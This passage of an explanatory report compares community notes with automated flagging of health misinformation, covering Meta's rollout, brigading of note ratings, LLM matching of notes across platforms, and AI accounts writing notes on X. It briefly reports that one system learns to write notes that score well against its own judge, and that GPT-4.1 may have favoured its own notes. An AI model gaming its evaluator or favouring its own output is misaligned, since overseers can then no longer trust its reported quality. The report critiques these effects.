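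The Board was also concerned about countries divided by ethnicity, language, religion or caste as well as politics. A model with one scale could count agreement within the majority as agreement across society, and the platform could then publish a misleading note about a minority. The same problem could affect notes on a health rumour that blames one ethnic group for an outbreak.

The Board advised Meta to give more weight to the harm that notes might cause than to the harm they might fail to prevent. This rule is sensible for deciding where to introduce notes. It makes less sense for deciding whether to end fact-checking, because parents who refuse a vaccine after seeing an uncorrected false post are no better off than parents misled by a bad note.

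In June 2026, Meta replied in its *Community Notes PAO* that it would implement the recommendation in part. It promised to update the Board and consider its criteria, but did not say what form its reports would take. By September it had begun testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, whose governments have long records of repression. Contributors in the 16 countries can sign up, but Meta will not publish notes or phase out fact-checking there until it is confident that the system works well. The Board's advice concerns the launch, so testing notes in Nicaragua and Venezuela does not contradict it, but publishing them there soon probably would.

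Meta's notes support six languages, including Spanish, so post C, the Spanish version of post B, could already receive a note for readers in the US. In Mexico, the post would still depend on fact-checkers.

### Notes compared with automated flagging

The MMR claim is one of the strongest examples in favor of automated flagging. WHO has published a verdict on it, and a claim matcher can compare post B and each new version of the claim with that verdict within seconds, at any hour. The matcher doesn't have to wait for volunteers with opposing views to agree about vaccines. A note on B would usually take most of a day to appear, if it appeared at all, and would correct only that post unless the platform also showed it on matching ones.

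Software has much less of an advantage with a new rumour that nobody has checked, and professional fact-checkers can be slow. During the 2022 US midterm elections, their median article appeared four days after a false story first circulated, according to a study that Laprevotte cites. A well-informed contributor can write a note within an hour, though raters may take many more hours to approve it.

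Notes are most useful on posts that are hard to call true or false. For post D ("My nephew stopped talking a week after his jab"), a contributor could write that large studies have found no link between MMR and autism, without denying what happened to the boy. A classifier that only outputs "misinformation" or "not misinformation" has no suitable label for such a post. An LLM could write such a note, but people would still have to decide whether to trust it.

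The two methods also make different kinds of errors. Contributors choose posts that look wrong to them, so the system does not have to classify a million mostly harmless posts, and raters then reject most of the proposed notes. As a result, very few displayed notes are wrong, but most false posts probably have no note. An automated tool can catch far more false posts, but when false claims are rare, most of its flags may be wrong. A mistaken note also does less damage than a mistaken removal, because readers can still see the post and check the note's source.

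Because of this difference, notes are better suited to ambiguous posts. For copies and reworded versions of old claims, such as post B, waiting for volunteers to notice each version separately fails to use existing verdicts.

Users may accept notes as fair more readily than automated labels. No company employee or official chooses the verdict, and on X outsiders can rerun the algorithm on public data. Users usually cannot see the threshold that led to an automated label. But an automated label can cite a named fact-checker who publishes a method and corrects mistakes, whereas the people who write and rate notes are anonymous and do not have to explain their decisions. Meta's notes are also less open to inspection than X's. When the Board wrote its opinion, Meta had promised to publish comparable data but had not yet done so.

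Legitimacy also requires that people cannot rig the ratings. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Shadow of Ezra, an account with more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers, posted a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin B shots. A note refuting it was rated helpful within about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked its Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. The journalists found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing makes it likely that the appeal caused the change, but the journalists did not show this, and other raters could also have disliked the note.

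Blocking a note seems easier than getting one published. In Laprevotte's simulated attacks on X's system, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five such accounts together could promote only 4.0% of their targets. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of at least five notes that X has already published. This would have added 35,945 published notes and reduced successful suppression to 5.6%, but it would also have let the five accounts promote 17.7% of their targets. Any rule that publishes notes on less evidence faces a similar trade-off.

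People can also manipulate automated tools, mainly by editing posts slightly to evade detection, which one person can do alone. But this gets only the edited post past the software, whereas a group that votes down an accurate note removes the correction for everyone who sees the original post.

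## Notes written by AI and notes carried over to repeated posts

A community note normally appears under a single post. If someone uploads the same false meme again or rewords its message, volunteers may have to write and rate another note. Platforms can save them some of this work by showing an approved note on other posts it fits, or by letting AI write the drafts.

### Copies of a noted image or video

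Contributors on X can mark a note as being about an image or video, and X then shows it on other posts with the same picture or clip. When X, then called Twitter, introduced this for images in 2023, it set the matching to favour precision. It warned that the software would miss some images that a person would see as matches, according to Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*. X later extended the matching to videos, Social Media Today reported.

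When Meta's software detects posts that are identical or nearly identical to a post with a note in the same app, Meta asks contributors whether the note belongs on those posts too and adds it only if enough of them agree (*Community Notes*). This takes longer, but it protects someone who reposts a false meme to refute it. Because Meta matches posts only within the same app, a note on an Instagram post does not carry over to the same meme on Facebook.

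Either system could put a note on post A, the cropped copy of the MMR meme, if the software recognises the cropped image. Neither covers post B ("Those measles shots made our kids autistic"), which repeats the meme's claim in different words and without the picture.

### Reusing notes when the wording changes

Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, tested whether a note written for one post could be reused when the same claim appeared in different words. The Stanford researchers took notes that raters on X had found helpful and looked for posts on Bluesky, a smaller network, that the notes would also fit. The notes covered all subjects, not just health.

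They began with 1,860 pairs, each made up of a post and its note, from posts written between 25 and 31 May 2026. They could still retrieve the posts for 1,551 pairs, and 961 of those were in English. They then dropped 97 pairs in which the note was about the account itself, such as an impersonator, and 398 in which the note depended on a particular image or video. After they merged repeated claims and did a final check, 340 text claims remained. A system that matches only text would have to leave out the notes that depended on an image or video, which were about four in ten of the English notes.

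For each claim, the researchers searched 12.8 million Bluesky posts from 25 May to 7 June with BM25 and with embeddings. Two of them judged between 22 and 40 candidates per claim. They counted a note as applicable if it would help prevent a reasonable reader of the new post from being misled. This test suits a platform better than asking whether two posts make the same claim. A note on the MMR research would apply to post D ("My nephew stopped talking a week after his jab"), even if every word of D is true. It would not apply to post E, which already denies the claim.

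Of the 340 claims, 140 (41.2%) appeared on Bluesky, with 916 matches in total. Half of these claims had three matches or fewer, and the most common had 31. The real numbers are probably higher, because the researchers left out replies and checked at most 40 candidates per claim.

In 438 of the 916 matches (47.8%), a helpful note already existed on X when the Bluesky post appeared. In the rest, the note came a median of about 12 hours later, but 64% of these Bluesky posts could still have received it sooner after publication than the original X post did.

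The study covers only two weeks of Bluesky posts, so it cannot show how often a claim returns after months or years. An archive of old notes might be especially useful for long-lived claims like the one about MMR, as long as someone checks that the notes are still correct.

### How the matching works and what it costs

Like other claim matchers, the Stanford system narrows the field with cheaper methods before an LLM decides. It has three stages:

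1. The software drops posts of one or two words, then posts whose words have too little in common with any note or the post it corrected, and finally posts whose embeddings are too far from all of them. About 10,700 of every million posts remain.
2. It picks the three notes whose embeddings are closest to each remaining post.
3. An LLM reads the new post, the note and the X post for which someone wrote the note, and decides whether the note applies.

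They tested three LLMs for the last stage on 300 pairs, half of them applicable.

| LLM | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.6% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.0% | 64.7% |

The researchers chose Sol because they considered a wrong note worse than a missing one. With Sol, the full system recovered 635 of 906 Bluesky posts known to match a note, a recall of 70.1%. Of the 271 missed posts, the first two stages lost nine and Sol rejected 262. True recall is probably lower, because the researchers had found the 906 posts with BM25 and embeddings.

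To measure precision, they ran the system on 1.78 million Bluesky posts from two other days, using 811 notes from around the same time. They checked a random sample of its matches by hand, and 135 of the 186 English ones were right, a precision of 72.6%. This is much lower than Sol's 96.0% on the balanced pairs, but the difference is about what one would expect when matches are rare. Only 7.7% of the candidate pairs that the researchers had labelled were applicable. At that share, Sol's recall of 64.7% and false-alarm rate of 2.7% would give

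precision = (0.077 × 0.647) / (0.077 × 0.647 + 0.923 × 0.027) ≈ 0.67

If a platform displayed these matches automatically, more than a quarter of the notes would appear under posts they did not fit. People also find it difficult to judge whether a note fits a post. Before discussing their answers, the two annotators disagreed on about a quarter of the sampled matches, and their kappa was only 0.297. Half of the disagreements involved just two notes, so the result might change noticeably in a week with different notes.

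The system costs about $151 per million posts, of which $149 is for Sol. At the study's rate of around 900,000 posts a day, that is less than $140 a day. With a library of several years of notes, more posts would probably pass the first stage, which would raise the cost.

Some of the errors come from missing context. In one example, a post said only that "that guy" was sorry because he got caught. The LLM matched it to a note about a celebrity's apology, although nothing in the post identified the celebrity. Arora and colleagues suggest first asking whether both posts concern the same person and event, and only then whether the note corrects the new post. The system could also read the post the author was replying to, and decline to match if the subject was still unclear.

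Errors can also occur when two posts refer to different times. For example, a note correcting today's temperature does not apply to a forecast for tomorrow, even if both posts give the same number. Notes are harder to reuse than fact-checks in this respect because they are short, often rely on the original post to make sense, and may not indicate when their information stops being valid.

The researchers also built a working version, CrossNote, which labels each matching Bluesky post and replies with the note. They do not run it continuously, and it does not yet check earlier posts when a new note becomes available.

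### AI accounts that write notes on X

In 2025, X began accepting notes from approved AI accounts. These accounts can write only about posts that enough users have flagged. X marks their notes as AI-written, and human raters judge them by the same rules as other notes.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one of these accounts from November 2025 to January 2026. One LLM, Grok-4-fast, searched the web and X for evidence. Another, GPT-5-mini, checked whether the post needed a note and whether the evidence was sufficient, and if so wrote the note. Software then checked the note's links, length and quality before submitting it. The account wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Together the notes received 108,169 ratings.

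Raters of all political leanings preferred the AI notes on average. An average AI note received "helpful" ratings from 80% of left-leaning raters, 90% of those in the centre and 73% of right-leaning raters, compared with 68%, 77% and 67% for human notes. The advantage was largest on posts about health and medicine and posts about conspiracy theories. Li and Bakker treat this comparison between topics as exploratory, and suggest that these topics suit an LLM because authoritative sources are easy to find.

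The difference looks smaller when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were equal in 71% of these cases, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the US think tank R Street Institute, covers all AI accounts on X from September 2025 to March 2026. The institute found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes but only 8.9% of human notes. Li and Bakker's overall figures show the opposite, with 13.1% for their AI writer and 18.0% for people.

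| Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All notes on X (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Notes on the same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| The same, only notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| The same, only notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of AI writers' advantage in R Street Institute's figures, because they seem to work on posts where any note is more likely to succeed. People can write about any post, and 17.6% of their notes are on posts they consider not misleading. Many of their other notes warn about cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers mostly leave alone. On the flagged posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer chose, human notes succeeded 18.0% of the time, about twice the general rate for human notes.

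In Li and Bakker's figures, human notes were displayed more often than AI notes, mostly because they came earlier and got more ratings. The AI writer could only respond to a post after users had flagged it, so where a post had both types of note, 66% of the human notes came first. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and human notes 51, and X's scoring model lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the display rates were almost equal.

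Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in display rates was not statistically significant. AI notes therefore seem about as likely to appear as human notes on the same post with similar exposure. Raters reject AI notes less often. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 0.6% of AI notes and 4.6% of human notes ended up rated not helpful.

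### AI notes on health posts

Li and Bakker's test covered many topics, and they did not report a separate display rate for health. CrowdNotes+ and EvoNote, two systems built for health posts, have more detailed results, but their developers tested them on past posts, without X's raters.

CrowdNotes+, by Wu and colleagues, can write a note from links that a person supplies, or find the evidence itself. In the second case, an LLM writes several different search queries, chooses the most useful results one at a time and writes the note from them. The researchers tested it on 1,268 health posts. Raters on X had found half of the original human notes helpful and the other half not helpful.

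LLM judges checked whether each note's sources were relevant, whether the note represented them correctly, and whether it helped the reader. A note had to pass all three checks.

| Writer | Passed with human links | Passed with its own search | Preferred to the human note by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.8% | 81.2% | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 79.2% | 77% |
| MedGemma-27B | 55.0% | 69.3% | 62% |

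Only 39.4% of the human notes passed, but raters had already rejected half of the human notes. Of the human notes that raters had approved, 73.2% passed, compared with 92.1% of o3's notes on the same posts. GPT-4.1 judged the first two checks and also wrote some of the notes, so it may have favoured its own. The last column is better evidence because it comes from three people who compared 100 pairs of notes without knowing who had written them.

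The checks also found problems in notes that people had approved. About 11% cited irrelevant sources and another 14% misrepresented relevant ones. One note answered a false claim that 90% of vaccinated people had an irreversible heart condition, but linked to a page on heart disease that did not mention the vaccines. Another answered a claim that vaccines had caused a rise in cancer by saying that cancer rates had fallen since the pandemic began. The study it cited had found fewer diagnoses, which can happen when fewer people see a doctor. Given the same study, GPT-4.1 explained the difference between fewer diagnoses and lower cancer rates.

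AI can also choose evidence badly. When one post misused a paper from a British medical journal, the human contributor linked to the paper, while the LLM linked to a press release. However, GPT-4.1 judged the sources o3 chose to be more useful than those humans chose in 66% of cases and less useful in 22%.

EvoNote, by Fu and colleagues, is designed to learn from earlier corrections. Two experts read 200 helpful health notes and grouped the errors the notes corrected into nine patterns. GPT-4.1 then sorted the rest of the 4,874 notes into these nine patterns or a catch-all category.

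| Pattern | What a note usually has to check |
|---|---|
| Misleading statistics | The original data, the period and the group counted |
| Exaggerated vaccine risks | Whether the vaccine caused the reported harm |
| Unsupported causes | Whether the evidence is only an anecdote or a correlation |
| Hidden cures or cover-ups | What evidence exists on the treatment or policy |
| Official statements out of context | What the institution actually said |
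| Misused research | The study's design and what it can show |
| Old or mismatched images and quotations | Where and when they first appeared |
| Wrong explanations of diseases or the body | How the process really works |
| Misleading advice or treatment claims | Whether the advice is safe and effective |

The researchers also report that between 94% and 99% of posts had an earlier post that needed a similar correction. This is weak evidence of repetition. The researchers counted two corrections as similar if they were closer to each other than a set share of randomly chosen pairs, 95% under the strictest threshold. Even if no correction recurred, 5% of pairs would pass that threshold by chance. Assuming the comparisons are independent, a post compared with 100 unrelated earlier ones would have a 99.4% chance of at least one match (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The researchers call the thresholds descriptive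 and not a formal test.

For each post, EvoNote identifies the claims to check, searches the web, reads pages and either writes a note or stops if it finds too little evidence. An LLM then reviews the whole process, and another step turns the review into short lessons. A lesson might be to find the original source and the sample size whenever a post quotes a statistic. EvoNote retrieves the relevant lessons when it processes later posts, but the underlying model, MedGemma-27B, does not change.

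A GPT-4.1 judge preferred EvoNote's notes to the human ones on 89.6% of 1,200 posts, counting ties as half. Without the stored lessons, the figure was 84.3%, so most of the advantage came from the basic method, and the lessons added about five points. EvoNote took under two minutes per note on average. It also produced notes that passed the three checks for 82% of 300 newer posts whose human notes had not yet received a verdict.

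The preference for EvoNote is probably overstated. Half of the human notes were again ones that raters had rejected. Where the judge considered the human note helpful, it preferred EvoNote's in 74.1% of cases, counting ties as half. The final judge assesses whether a note is easy to understand, meaningful for the reader's health, useful for safe action and trustworthy. The LLM that reviews EvoNote's work uses the same four criteria, so the system learns to write notes that score well on the test. The judge, GPT-4.1, did agree with most human annotators in 91% of the cases they checked. But the preference was much narrower in Li and Bakker's test on X, which is a reason to expect a smaller advantage in practice, although their writer and topics were different.

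### Too few raters

Drafting notes quickly does not help much if nobody rates them. Arora and colleagues found that the number of notes submitted on X rose by 59% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of ratings changed little, so ratings per note fell by 35%. In R Street Institute's data, 71.5% of AI notes still had no verdict, and those that received one waited a median of 6.0 hours, about as long as human notes. EvoNote could draft a note on post B within two minutes, but readers would probably not see it for hours, if at all.

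AI writers also take up raters' time with unnecessary notes. When raters called an AI note unhelpful, they gave "note not needed" as a reason in 50.6% of cases, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. An AI writer working on health posts could make the same mistake with the joke about connecting a vaccinated father to Bluetooth.

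The R Street Institute suggests sending raters first to notes by writers with a good record. It estimates that 7,040 AI notes lacked nothing but enough ratings, and that 6,193 of these would be approved if they received enough. The second figure is optimistic because it depends on the neglected notes being as good as those that attracted raters. The institute also proposes AI raters whose votes would count for less than human ones. That would speed up verdicts, but it would weaken one of the main reasons to trust a note: people who usually disagree have approved it. Full Fact (2025) proposes using AI to merge unpublished notes on the same topic into one, so that raters would not divide their attention among several versions.

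Reusing approved notes would save more work on old claims. Raters could approve one good note on MMR and autism, and software could suggest it for post B and later versions. More than a quarter of such suggestions were wrong in Arora and colleagues' test, so a platform should ask raters whether the note fits before displaying it, as Meta does for copies. Checking the fit is less work than judging a new note and its sources.

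### Shared sources and a few busy accounts

AI writers depend heavily on published work by journalists and fact-checkers. In Li and Bakker's test, 7.7% of AI notes cited Reuters and 3.9% cited the fact-checking site Snopes, compared with 1.6% and 0.7% of human notes. R Street Institute also found that AI writers often cited Reuters, AP, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact. A decline in fact-checking would therefore hurt both AI writers and human contributors.

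A preference for official sources can also lead to errors. Wu and colleagues found that LLMs cited health authorities and other institutions more often than people did. Citing these sources usually improves a note, but an AI writer that relies on the CDC's current page on vaccines and autism could leave post B uncorrected, or even write a note against post E.

A few accounts produce most of the AI notes. In R Street Institute's data, 24 AI accounts wrote all 31,464 AI notes, and seven of them wrote more than 2,000 each. Over the whole period, AI notes made up 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of those displayed. X has not disclosed who runs these accounts or which models they use. If one popular model gets a medical study wrong, several accounts could repeat the error on many posts within a day.

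Media notes could spread such an error further because they appear on every post with the same image or video. X lets an AI account write them if, over the past 90 days, it has at least 100 more notes rated helpful than not helpful. Raters must still agree that the note fits all of those posts. This should stop many irrelevant notes, but raters may not notice that a note misreads a study, since they have approved health notes that misrepresented their sources.

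Note quality also varies between AI accounts. Of the AI notes that received a verdict, 88.8% were rated helpful, but the rate was only 31.6% for one account and 46.2% for another. The R Street Institute recommends suspending accounts that consistently do badly. That rule would probably remove those two, but it would not catch an account whose mistakes convince raters.
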